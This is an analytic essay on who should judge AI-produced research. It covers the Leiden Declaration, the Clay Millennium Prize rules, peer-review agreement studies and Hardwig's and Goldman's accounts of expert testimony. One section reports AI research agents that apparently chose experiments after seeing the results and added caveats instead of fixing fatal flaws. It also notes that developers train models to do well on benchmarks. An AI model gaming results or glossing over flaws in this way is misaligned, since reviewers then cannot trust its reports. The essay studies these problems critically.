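Many mathematicians share the medallists' view that the aim is understanding, and some add that this understanding has to be human. The Institute of Mathematics and its Applications (IMA), in *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, quotes Fields medallist Peter Scholze to this effect. Michael Harris, a Columbia University professor who co-wrote the Leiden Declaration, says much the same in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026).

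The premise rules out machines as judges, but it doesn't specify which people should judge. The executives of an AI company who want famous proofs to advertise their model have human aims too, and so do their shareholders. Most of the disagreement between the mathematicians and the companies is about who should judge.

The aims also concern people and things that have no say. The Leiden document says that mathematicians have a duty to care for other people and for the environment, and it expresses concern about the long-term future of the discipline. The Clay Mathematics Institute, a foundation that offers prizes for famous unsolved problems, takes a similarly long view. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) describes those problems as a focus for a struggle to deepen human understanding "across generations and cultures". The environment can't express a view on research priorities,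 and mathematicians who will be born in 2080 can't do so yet. People alive now hold the aim of caring for them, but they are not the ones who will find out whether a result has served that aim.

The weakest step is the claim that those who hold an aim are the proper judges of what serves it. A woman with cancer wants to get better, and nobody has a better claim to that aim, but she can't tell which of two drugs will shrink her tumour. Her oncologist may know from clinical trials, and one day a system like SPARK may predict it better than the oncologist. She has the right to refuse either drug whether or not she knows any pharmacology. Similarly, a number theorist who wants to understand the primes may be wrong about which of forty new papers would help her most.

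A good reply to this is that people often form their aims partly while judging. To the patient, getting better might mean living as long as possible or being well enough to go to her daughter's wedding in June. She may find out which she wants only when she has to choose between a harsh drug and a mild one. Software that picks a drug to serve her stated aim has to use some definition of getting better. If she accepts its choice without thinking, that definition becomes hers by default.

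The Leiden paper argues that doing mathematics develops people's judgement as well as producing results, often because they direct their own work. Mathematicians then need that judgement to find "new and significant research questions". If machines chose all the questions, a field might keep getting answers for years while losing the people who would know what to ask next. Scholze seems to have something similar in mind when he compares mathematical ideas to children, which have to grow over the years. He says he works on his own ideas without AI.

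However, the reply applies only to vague aims, and many aims are precise. A doctor can let a machine measure whether a drug lowers blood pressure without changing what the patient wants. The reply also doesn't show that delegation makes people's aims worse. Aims change when a student defers to a teacher or a researcher to a funding agency, and sometimes the new aims are better.

The argument for giving people the final say applies only when they actually judge. A patient who signs a consent form without reading it learns nothing about what she wants. In *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, Leonel, Du and Eyal (2026) draw this distinction for laboratories. They see the difficulty less as keeping people present than as keeping them meaningfully engaged with opaque systems.

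So the argument from human aims supports a form of the authority claim but not the detection claim. It gives people good grounds to set their aims, revise them as they learn more and settle conflicts between them, and those grounds would remain even if a machine were more accurate. But if a machine turns out to be better at finding the results that serve an aim, the person with the last word has a reason, based on her own aim, to take the machine's findings seriously.

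### Who answers for a proof

The Leiden text grounds people's authority mainly in responsibility. About 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and others met at Leiden University in September 2025, and 16 of them spent the following eight months drafting it. They released it on 2 June 2026, and Harris reports that more than 2,100 mathematicians had signed by 11 June. The text asks mathematicians to disclose the tools they use but doesn't call for a ban on AI. It says that responsibility for a paper's correctness and citations "remains exclusively with the human authors", and that credit should go to people and never to automated systems.

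None of this requires people to be more accurate than machines. As one safeguard against faulty proofs, the authors suggest that professional organisations might insist on formal verification where appropriate, and might also require a human description of the central arguments. A machine can then check the proof while a person takes responsibility for the result.

The stated reason for this is that mathematics rewards merit, which it can do only if specific people take credit and responsibility for results. More practically, a human author can explain a doubtful step when a colleague asks about it, and she has a motive to take care beforehand because carelessness would damage her reputation. A language model lacks that motive because it has no career to lose.

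OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper fits this scheme badly. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper lists OpenAI as its author but acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models produced it together. Henry Wilton's objection to the October manuscripts applies here too, because a reader can't tell from a company's name on the title page whom to ask about a particular lemma.

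A named person is not always a strong safeguard either. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines of code, or 250,000 pages, according to Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. Nobody can answer for a text of that length by having read it. Alpöge can answer for it only in the way that a manager answers for the work of a large staff, by relying on the checks and undertaking to put right whatever turns out to be wrong. (Whether it is fair to blame people for outputs they could not control is a question about the design of oversight.)

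Credit may be even harder to keep with people than responsibility. The blogger profbachman points out in *The Leiden Declaration* that mathematicians normally cite the work a proof uses directly, but not the work those sources relied on. As machine-made theorems come between new proofs and the human theorems those proofs indirectly rely on, the human theorems will drop out of the reference lists, even if AI developers have the best intentions. The blogger complains that the declaration largely ignores this problem.

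In discussing autonomy, the paper raises the concern that, as technology companies become more involved, researchers will favour questions that machines can handle over those that experts judge more deeply significant. This is an authority claim made on behalf of one profession, whereas Kitcher wanted citizens to choose the most basic questions. Taxpayers who fund a mathematics department might well prefer the questions that machines can settle cheaply. The paper's answer is that self-direction has long been a key source of the discipline's strength. This defends the profession's authority by appealing to its record, so it depends on a detection claim that mathematicians are good at recognising what matters.

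### A prize that waits two years

The Clay Mathematics Institute has to decide who gets its prize money, so it has written down in some detail who judges what. In 2000 it offered $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Its current procedure, set out in *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), dates from September 2018. *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, the institute's web page introducing that document, calls it a complete statement and says the institute will offer no further guidance on it.

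A solution must first appear in a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute, or in another outlet that the institute approves. At least two years must then pass while mathematicians examine the work, and it must gain general acceptance among mathematicians worldwide. To judge acceptance, the institute may consider the number and quality of the independent researchers who have written about the solution, the conferences that have discussed it and the awards it has received. The institute then decides whether to study the solution in detail. If it does, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including at least two experts in the area, and makes its decision after they report.

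The institute's decisions are final, and nobody can appeal them. It need not follow the advice it receives. It gives no explanation to the people whose work it evaluates, and it normally keeps records of its deliberations secret for fifty years. It may also change the rules at its sole discretion, which Hart's scorer can't do.

The institute still doesn't have quite the freedom of scorer's discretion, because it has bound itself to pay only for solutions that mathematicians in general accept. It makes the final decision on the money but relies on other people for most of the mathematics. If it gave the prize for a false proof, the award would stand and the proof would still be false. Like Jackson, the institute makes an exception for new evidence, which may lead it to reconsider a refusal, but not until two years after the new information comes to light.

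The procedure was slow even before AI. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and the institute announced the prize in 2010, according to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*. The conjecture is the only one of the seven problems the institute lists as solved.

Verifying the proof of the Riemann hypothesis took far less time than official recognition will. Alpöge released his Lean proof on 20 November, and the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library independently verified it the next day. MathWorld, an online encyclopedia, now correctly lists the hypothesis as "solved" in its column for mathematical status and "active" in its column for the institute's status. The institute can't award the prize before December 2028, and probably not until later, since the two-year waiting period begins only when a qualifying outlet publishes the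 proof.

On 4 December the Clay Mathematics Institute called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" and said it looked forward to the struggle for "a rigorous human understanding" of the hypothesis. It acknowledged that it had devised its rules when formal verification was far less developed, but maintained that the principles behind them, which concern correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding", were still valid. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, was more tentative about the prize itself. Forshaw quotes him as saying that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute has not decided what to do.

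The December wording goes further than the 2018 rules, which refer to acceptance, examination and consensus but don't use the word "understanding". The difference hardly mattered when the institute wrote the rules, because mathematicians generally accepted a long proof only after some of them had understood it. Now they can accept the Riemann hypothesis because a program has checked the proof, without knowing why the hypothesis is true. If that kind of acceptance is enough, the two-year wait does little for a machine-checked proof except leave time to sort out the credit. If acceptance has to come from understanding, the institute could withhold the prize until people understand the solution, even if it is correct and everybody accepts it.

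The institute seems to lean towards requiring understanding. That would suit its purpose but make it harder to say who has earned the money. If the prize is for understanding, the mathematicians who spend the next few years explaining Alpöge's proof have some claim to a share. The institute may include people whose earlier work is crucial to a solution, but its rules make no provision for those who explain the solution afterwards.

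The Navier–Stokes problem raises a different difficulty, because a solution must answer the question in the official description. Roughly, the question is whether a smooth fluid flow can break down. In OpenAI's proof, a fluid that starts smooth and at rest develops a singularity, a point where the equations stop making sense, in finite time. The company says that putting the proof into Lean and verifying it took 17 hours, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

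But the fluid breaks down only when a smooth outside force acts on it. The official description allows such a force. Scientific American reported in September 2026 that the problem as Clay wrote it is solved, but that many experts think of the problem without the force, and that it isn't clear whether the method could ever work without it.

In this case the institute could apply its rules correctly and still leave many mathematicians dissatisfied. It judged the significance of the seven problems when it chose them, before anyone had solved one. Its rules require only an answer to each problem as written, and the Navier–Stokes problem as written turned out to be easier to solve than the one many experts had in mind. For most of the problems, the institute can award a small prize for a counterexample that leaves the real question open. It can't do this for Navier–Stokes, because an answer in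 either direction counts as a full solution. If mathematicians come to accept the proof, the institute will have to pay the full million dollars, refuse to pay, or change its rules.

OpenAI has said that it does not intend to claim the prize, The Next Web reports. The institute could still award it, because it takes no submissions and is supposed to notice solutions itself. It also pays special attention to whether a solution depends on earlier insights. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster insists that the key ideas behind the Navier–Stokes proof belong to Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba. If the institute agrees, it can include them in the award, and they might be the only people to receive any money if OpenAI doesn't claim a share.

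## How well experts judge importance in their own field

The Leiden Declaration's case for letting mathematicians choose their own questions assumes that experts can tell what is important in their own subject. Little of the available evidence comes from mathematics. Most comes from machine learning, where conferences publish reviewers' scores, and from one very large survey of working scientists.

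### Five ideas for every author

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked scientists to judge ideas that AI had derived from the scientists' own papers. The study started from 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before peer review), of which about 68% were in biology, 20% in medicine, 9% in the social sciences and 3% in chemistry.

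For each preprint, a language model extracted the puzzle that the authors tried to solve and some background, but left out their answer. One puzzle was why small loans to groups, in which every member is liable if one defaults, are repaid at higher rates than loans to similar individuals. The human hypothesis was that group members watch and put pressure on one another. Then 26 language models proposed their own hypotheses, using only the puzzle and the background.

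The researchers sent each author five of these hypotheses, chosen to be as different as possible. Of the 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 (6%) took part, and 5,259 of them supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Those who took part resembled those who didn't in age, publications, citations and earlier use of AI, though people with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to reply.

Three of the four scales ran from 1 to 9. For novelty, 1 meant that the hypothesis only rephrased the background, and 9 meant that it stood out from the background and could have a range of interesting implications if confirmed. For feasibility, a high score meant that the scientist could easily imagine an experiment to test the hypothesis. For probability, 5 meant an even chance that the hypothesis was true, and 9 meant that it was very likely true even without a test. After reading all five hypotheses,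 the scientist also rated how likely she was to study each one for a new paper, which Bao and colleagues call adoption.

None of these scales directly measures whether a hypothesis matters. Adoption comes closest because it records whether a specialist would spend her own time on the idea, but she might turn down an important idea because her laboratory lacks the equipment.

To keep generous and harsh raters from distorting the results, the researchers compared each scientist's ratings of her own five ideas. An extra point for probability went with a rise of 0.31 in adoption, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Scientists mostly favoured ideas that were likely to work over ideas that would surprise them. This preference was stronger in biology and medicine than in the social sciences, which the researchers suggest may be because failed experiments cost more in biology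 and medicine.

Scientists also preferred ideas like their own. The researchers measured similarity with a program that turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists, with a score of 1 for texts it treats as identical in meaning. Among ideas with equal ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability, a 0.1 increase in similarity to the scientist's own hypothesis was associated with an increase of about 0.13 in adoption, slightly more than the increase associated with an extra point for novelty. Similar ideas also got higher ratings for probability and feasibility, and lower ones for novelty.

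Bao and colleagues call this preference a bias. That may be too harsh, because an author has usually tested her hypothesis, and if the data supported it, she has good reason to think similar ideas are sound. It is less clear why she would want to write another paper so close to her last one, unless familiarity itself strongly affects her choice.

Highly cited scientists were less willing to adopt AI's ideas, especially in the social sciences, although they didn't rate the ideas' quality any lower. Bao and colleagues think the senior social scientists are right to be sceptical, since AI ideas in those fields scored worse for novelty, feasibility and probability. But those scores also came from social scientists, so they aren't independent evidence that the sceptics are right. The scientists knew that they were judging AI's ideas, and nobody tested any of the hypotheses, so the survey measures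 what specialists would pursue but not whether they would be right to pursue it.

Language models were poor at predicting the ratings. Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research used the same scales as the people, and none reached a correlation above 0.35 with the human ratings on any scale. (A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means they are unrelated.) The models gave most ideas a score just above the middle. When the researchers asked them which of two hypotheses was better, their choice agreed with the scientist's ratings 53% to 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Rewording the question could change their answers. All three models date from 2025, but *Beyond Better Ideas* (October 2026) reports that AI judges still matched a human panel's ranking of research proposals less well than individual human reviewers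 did.

Bao and colleagues found that training a fairly small open model, Qwen3-14B, on some of the scientists' ratings helped it predict which hypothesis they would prefer in pairs it had not seen. The biology version picked the preferred hypothesis 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability, and the social sciences version did about as well. The model's instructions included the scientist's own hypotheses, so it may have partly learned to recognise ideas that resembled them. A model that predicts scientists' ratings accurately will also reproduce their preference for familiar ideas.

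### What 61% agreement implies

Bao and colleagues also measured how often human reviewers agree with one another, using reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, most of them in computer science. For each pair of papers at a conference, they compared one reviewer's score for each paper, ignoring ties, and checked whether scores from other reviewers put the pair in the same order. The orders matched 61% of the time.

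Each comparison usually involved four people, because different reviewers handle different papers. Some reviewers are stricter than others, which lowers the measured agreement, so two colleagues who had both read both papers would probably agree more often. The trained model predicted which of two hypotheses a single person had preferred, whereas the reviewers' figure compares different people's scores for whole papers, so the model's 62% to 69% doesn't show that it judges better than people do.

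An idealised calculation gives a sense of how much reviewers have in common if they agree this often. Suppose that scores follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that the scores two reviewers give to the same paper have correlation r. The chance that they put two randomly chosen papers in the same order is then

agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. If r is 0, they agree half the time, as they would by tossing coins, and if r is 1, they always agree. Setting agreement to 0.61 gives an arcsine of 0.11π, or about 0.346, so r is about 0.34.

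This is only an approximation, because real scores are whole numbers with many ties, but measured values are similar. *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* (2025) reports correlations between pairs of reviewers at ICLR 2023, a large machine-learning conference. They ranged from 0.24 for reviewers with little confidence in their verdicts to 0.49 for the most confident (a tenth of the total). At a smaller conference on computational neuroscience, where people scored short abstracts, the correlation was 0.16.

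Panels do better than individuals because personal quirks partly cancel out. If two separate panels each average the scores of k reviewers, the correlation between the two averages is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r at 0.34, this formula gives about 0.61 for panels of three and 0.80 for panels of eight. According to the first formula, these values mean that two panels of three would order a pair of papers the same way about 71% of the time, and two panels of eight only about 80%.

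Low agreement limits accuracy. If one of two papers really is better, two reviewers who order them differently can't both be right. Reviewers disagree on 39% of pairs, and one of them is wrong each time, so on average a reviewer orders at most 80.5% of pairs correctly, and only reaches that figure if reviewers are right whenever they agree. In the normal model the limit is lower, because the correlation between a typical reviewer's scores and the papers' real quality can't exceed the square root of r, here 0.58. That corresponds to ordering about 70% of pairs correctly, which reviewers manage only if real quality is the only thing their scores have in common.

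Even high agreement wouldn't prove that reviewers are right. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, imagine two committees that accept papers according to how many references each one has, and so agree perfectly while making bad choices. Since some errors are unavoidable, Cortes and Lawrence think it may be better for them to vary, because consistent errors would shut out the same kind of paper every time. *APRES* (2026) reports that committees of language models can be much more consistent than human committees, but the models may simply share the same mistakes.

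The 80% limit also depends on there being one right order. One reviewer may care mostly about whether a method is rigorous and another about whether anyone will use it, and both may judge correctly by their own criterion. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that this explains some of the disagreement, since reviewers had to combine quality, clarity, originality and significance into a single score and may have weighted them differently.

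### The same papers, judged twice

Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the leading machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2014, sent about a tenth of that year's submissions to two committees that worked independently. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26%. Each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers and rejected about half of those the other accepted.

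By 2021 the conference had grown more than fivefold, and many people suspected that reviewing had become more arbitrary. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment with 882 papers, without telling the committees that the papers were duplicated. Both committees accepted 99 papers. Neither accepted another 580, including 118 that the authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. The committees split on the remaining 203, or 23%. If they had accepted the same proportion at random, they would have split on about 35%, so they did better than chance. They also did no worse than in 2014.

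The two committees agreed on 77% of papers, most of which both rejected. One committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted, but accepted only about 15% of those that the other rejected.

Committees agreed least about the best papers. NeurIPS selects a few accepted papers for talks or short presentations, partly because they should interest a broad audience. One committee chose 29 papers and the other chose 25. Only three papers were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance.

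The organisers later asked the senior reviewers in charge of the split papers why the verdicts differed. In 48% of the answers, they said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In other cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof or a very similar earlier paper that the other had missed. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite verdicts.

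Authors were not much more consistent about their own work. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked co-authors to rank their jointly written papers, the co-authors disagreed about which of two papers was better roughly a third of the time.

The level of disagreement at NeurIPS does not seem unusual. *The Review Lottery* (2026) simulates pairs of committees from nine years of ICLR data, and with three reviewers per paper, their rate of disagreement matches the NeurIPS figure for 2021. Studies in other fields have found similar results for decades. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) recounts an experiment in which researchers resubmitted published papers to the journals that had recently printed them. Only three of 38 editors and reviewers recognized the resubmissions. Of the nine papers that went on to review, the journals rejected eight, mostly for serious flaws in method.

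### Scores and later citations

To check whether the reviewers had picked the right papers, Cortes and Lawrence looked at how often other researchers had cited the 2014 submissions after seven years. Citations are an imperfect measure of significance because they depend partly on fashion and on how well known the authors are, and they don't measure whether a result changed anything outside research. But they do give a rough idea of how much later researchers used a paper.

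Cortes and Lawrence found that reviewers' scores for the 414 accepted papers had a correlation of 0.05 with the logarithm of the citation count, which is indistinguishable from zero. They used the logarithm so that a few famous papers would not dominate. For 680 rejected papers that they traced, the correlation was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that the review process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

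The scores predicted influence poorly partly because the committee accepted only papers with high scores, and the small differences among those scores can't predict much. The main score also covered both rigour and influence. NeurIPS had asked separately whether each paper might have a major impact, and those answers predicted influence better, with a correlation of 0.16 among the accepted papers. The best predictor, at 0.25, was reviewers' confidence in their own verdicts. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that clear writing makes reviewers confident and also makes a paper easier for others to use.

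Later results vary a good deal. *ReviewGuard* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.18 between human ratings and citations for the 1,000 most-cited accepted papers in its data. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) reports higher correlations, 0.43 for accepted ICLR papers and 0.41 for rejected ones, but covers only 126 papers. If these held up in a larger sample, they would suggest that reviewers judge importance better than the 2014 figures indicate.

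Originality may be harder to recognise than usefulness. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) examines disruptiveness, roughly how far a paper turned later research in a new direction. Among 8,586 papers that ICLR accepted between 2017 and 2025, review scores were unrelated to disruptiveness. About 10.3% of the rejected papers ranked in the most disruptive tenth, compared with 9.5% of the accepted ones.

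Authors seem to know something about their papers that reviewers don't. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) uses rankings of their own papers that authors gave in 2023 to ICML, a third machine-learning conference. Among papers with similar review scores, those their authors had ranked highly went on to collect more citations than those ranked lower. This may be because an author has worked on each paper for months, while a reviewer has spent perhaps an hour on it. But authors can also raise the citation counts of the papers they like best by promoting them.

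### Recognition decades late

Seven years may be too short a time to judge a paper's importance. Some papers, known in citation research as sleeping beauties, attract almost no citations for decades before researchers take them up. *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (Ke et al., 2015) introduces a "beauty coefficient", B, to measure the delay.

Plot a paper's citations year by year. Draw a straight line from the number in its year of publication, c₀, to the number in its best year, cₘ, which comes m years later. A paper that catches on gradually stays close to this line, and one that sleeps stays far below it. For each year t, take the gap between the line and the actual number of citations, cₜ, and divide it by cₜ, or by 1 if there were no citations. Then add up the results from t = 0 to t = m:

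B = Σ [ (cₘ − c₀) · t/m + c₀ − cₜ ] / max(1, cₜ)

Suppose that a paper gets one citation in its year of publication and in each of the next 19 years, then 41 in year 20. A straight line from the first count to the last starts at 1 and rises by 2 a year, so the gap in year t is 2t until the final year, when it is zero. Each gap is divided by 1, so B is the sum of the gaps, 380. If citations had risen steadily along the line, B would be 0. *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) reports that the top 15 papers in Ke and colleagues' study all scored above 2,000. The formula works for any paper, but users have to decide how high a score makes a paper a sleeping beauty.

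A paper with few or no citations in its first five years has about a one in a thousand chance of late recognition, according to *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019). By this measure, experts who ignore a neglected paper are nearly always right. But the measure misses papers that deserved attention and never got it, because they look the same as worthless papers in the citation data.

A late awakening also doesn't prove that the first readers made a mistake. The climate data on syphilis lost their significance when someone found the bacterium, and a paper can similarly gain significance when a new instrument or theory gives people a use for it. B would be equally high whether the early readers had overlooked something or had no reason to care.

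### Ideas before and after the work

Conference reviewers can at least see a paper's results, but someone who reads a grant proposal or a list of AI-generated hypotheses has to guess how the work will turn out.

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked 79 researchers to rate ideas for studies of language models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Ideas from an AI system averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for ideas from human experts. The system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is long out of date, so these scores don't show how current AI compares with experts, but the data on how people judged the ideas are still useful.

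The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their ratings for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but barely with feasibility (0.10). The scientists in Bao's study gave probability the most weight, and feasibility about as much as novelty. The two groups worked in different fields, but I doubt that alone explains such a large difference.

 Bao's scientists were choosing what to study themselves, while these reviewers were rating projects that somebody else would have to carry out.

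The reviewers also agreed with each other less than reviewers of finished papers do. Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two halves, used one half's scores to pick out the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked these picks against the other half's scores. The halves agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. By the same measure, agreement was 66% at NeurIPS in 2021 and 72% at ICLR in 2024.

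In a second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea to carry out, from either an expert or the AI system. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each on the experiments and wrote short papers about them, which 58 reviewers scored without knowing where the ideas had come from. The average overall score fell from 5.4 before the experiments to 3.4 after them for the AI ideas, and from 4.6 to 4.0 for the human ideas. The AI ideas therefore ended with the lower score, although the difference was too small to be statistically significant with so few projects.

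The first reviewers had often assumed that a method would work, though one admitted that an AI idea was "pretty hard to predict" and that everything depended on the experiments. Reviewers of the finished papers could see when a method had failed to beat a simpler one, and they noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that hardly anyone had mentioned before. One AI idea had impressed people by promising ratings from native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried it out used a language model instead to save time and money, and a reviewer complained that the results were hard to trust. Six AI ideas lost a human evaluation in this way, but excluding them did not change the overall result.

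Scores given before the work was done were almost useless for predicting scores given afterwards. The correlation between overall scores was −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ones. For excitement about the AI ideas it was −0.32, so the ideas people had found most exciting tended to do worse. These figures are very uncertain because there were only 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones, and noise in both sets of scores would hide part of any real relationship. The ideas were also all about ways of prompting language models. Still, if experts could forecast well which ideas would succeed, we would expect at least some sign of it here.

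### Two clear rejections

Experts seem to judge much better when the work is finished and they know the question thoroughly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built on. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

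The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and were confident in their verdicts. David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personas, called the experiments "bizarre" and thought the agent had made its choices after seeing the results. Viet Nguyen objected that the other agent had tried a few signals from inside a model without success and concluded that no such signal could work. Both papers received 2 out of 4 for significance.

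These are specific faults that other people can check, and Kirgis and colleagues released the agent's paper and records for the one project that was already public. The two reviewers were also impressed by the literature reviews and found a few minor results interesting, including that training a model on only the style of harmful answers did not make it misbehave more widely.

AI reviewers had already raised many of the same objections. Each agent could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. This reviewer never recommended acceptance, but it listed the fatal problems alongside many small ones, and the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Africa and Nguyen knew which problems mattered most. They had spent months on the same questions, whereas the reviewers in Si and colleagues' second study spent an average of 52 minutes on each paper.

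Both reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The papers were also poor enough that the verdicts were probably easy. It is hard to tell how much more often the two reviewers accept good work than bad, because there was no good paper for them to accept. Someone who rejected every AI paper on principle would have returned the same two verdicts.

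## Judging results beyond one's own expertise

David Africa and Viet Nguyen could confidently reject the two AI-written papers because they had spent months on the same questions. Most people who must act on an AI result have not done such work. An oncologist who reads a prediction from SPARK has probably never written image-analysis code, and a number theorist reading a paper on fluid flow is close to a layperson. Philosophers wrote about this kind of dependence long before machines produced research, and their accounts are a good place to start.

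### Reasons at second hand

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, began with things he believed without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs but not for all of them, yet he still thought it rational to hold them. He argued that person B has good reasons to believe a claim if B has good reasons to believe that person A has good reasons to believe it, even if B cannot repeat A's inquiry, judge its merits or understand it.

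Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper on short-lived "charmed" particles that had 99 authors. Some 50 physicists spent about 50 person-years collecting the data, and the team then searched more than two million photographs to find 47 events worth measuring. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

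Hardwig concluded that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". A layperson who accepts that another person is an expert can raise an objection, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether it is a good one. Hardwig's main exception was for laypeople with reason to think the expert is biased, dishonest or giving in to pressure from colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to a layperson than to another expert, who can test the argument itself.

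Hardwig's argument is awkward for anyone who wants non-experts to have the final say on AI output. If the system knows more than the reviewer, the argument implies that she should defer to it on questions of fact, and a reviewer who always defers has no effect. If she overrules it, the less informed party has usually made the decision.

It isn't obvious that the argument extends to machines. Hardwig held that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. A reader who accepted one of the October manuscripts was trusting OpenAI, whose staff, in David Harvey's opinion, mostly didn't understand the papers, so that chain may not have ended with a person. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, a reply to Hardwig, rejects his view that the layperson has no evidence of her own, and counts her good reasons for trusting the expert as evidence for the claim. If that is right,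 the source at the end of the chain doesn't need to have reasons as a physicist does, as long as its reports are a good sign of the truth. Doctors already rely on blood tests in this way, but they have grounds for thinking that the laboratory's equipment is accurate. A non-expert needs similar grounds for trusting an AI system.

### Goldman's five sources, applied to a machine

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five sources of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts by their peers (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and past track records.

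Novices can seldom judge an expert's argument directly, because only specialists can check most of its premises. Goldman thought novices could still learn something from watching experts debate. If one expert answers every point and the other leaves objections unanswered, the first probably knows more. He warned against giving much weight to quick and smooth replies, since practised debaters and coached witnesses can produce them without knowing the subject.

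A language model can rebut any objection within seconds, even when the objection is correct, and a second copy can rebut the rebuttal. A novice watching the exchange sees both sides answer every objection. To judge between them, she would have to distinguish sound rebuttals from ones that only look sound, which takes expertise she lacks.

Agreement is more informative, but only if the sources are at least partly independent. Goldman showed this with Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change the odds that a hypothesis H is true. When expert X endorses H, a novice should multiply her odds by the chance that X would endorse it if it were true, divided by the chance that X would endorse it if it were false. When a second expert, Y, agrees, she should multiply them again by

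P(Y endorses H | X endorses H, and H is true) / P(Y endorses H | X endorses H, and H is false)

If Y is a devoted follower who believes whatever X believes, both probabilities are 1 and the odds don't change. The odds also don't change if Y is exactly as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector* of X.

Suppose two AI models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and a novice considers yes and no equally likely. If the first model answers yes, the odds that yes is correct become 4 to 1, or 80%. If the second model also answers yes and its errors are independent of the first's, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%. If the second is a copy of the first, they stay at 4 to 1. Now suppose the second model agrees with the first in 90% of the cases where the first is right and in 60% of those where it is wrong. The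 second model is still right 80% of the time, but its agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.5, to 6 to 1, or 86%.

Language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of test questions. On questions with four options, independent guesses among the wrong answers would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Human experts also influence one another, often through shared teachers, but the frequent disagreement among conference reviewers suggests that their judgements are at least partly independent.

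Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because established experts award them to people who have mastered the field's methods and basic facts. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) says that benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on them. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes a similar complaint about tests of AI research ability. A medical student who passes an examination can usually do much that it didn't cover, because people who have the tested abilities tend to have the related ones too. This holds much less reliably for language models, so it is riskier to infer untested abilities from their scores.

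Reports from outside evaluators can help, but they may not be fully independent. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It stated at the top of its report that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR was right to disclose this, and OpenAI may not have changed anything, but readers have less reason to trust an evaluation that the evaluated company had to approve.

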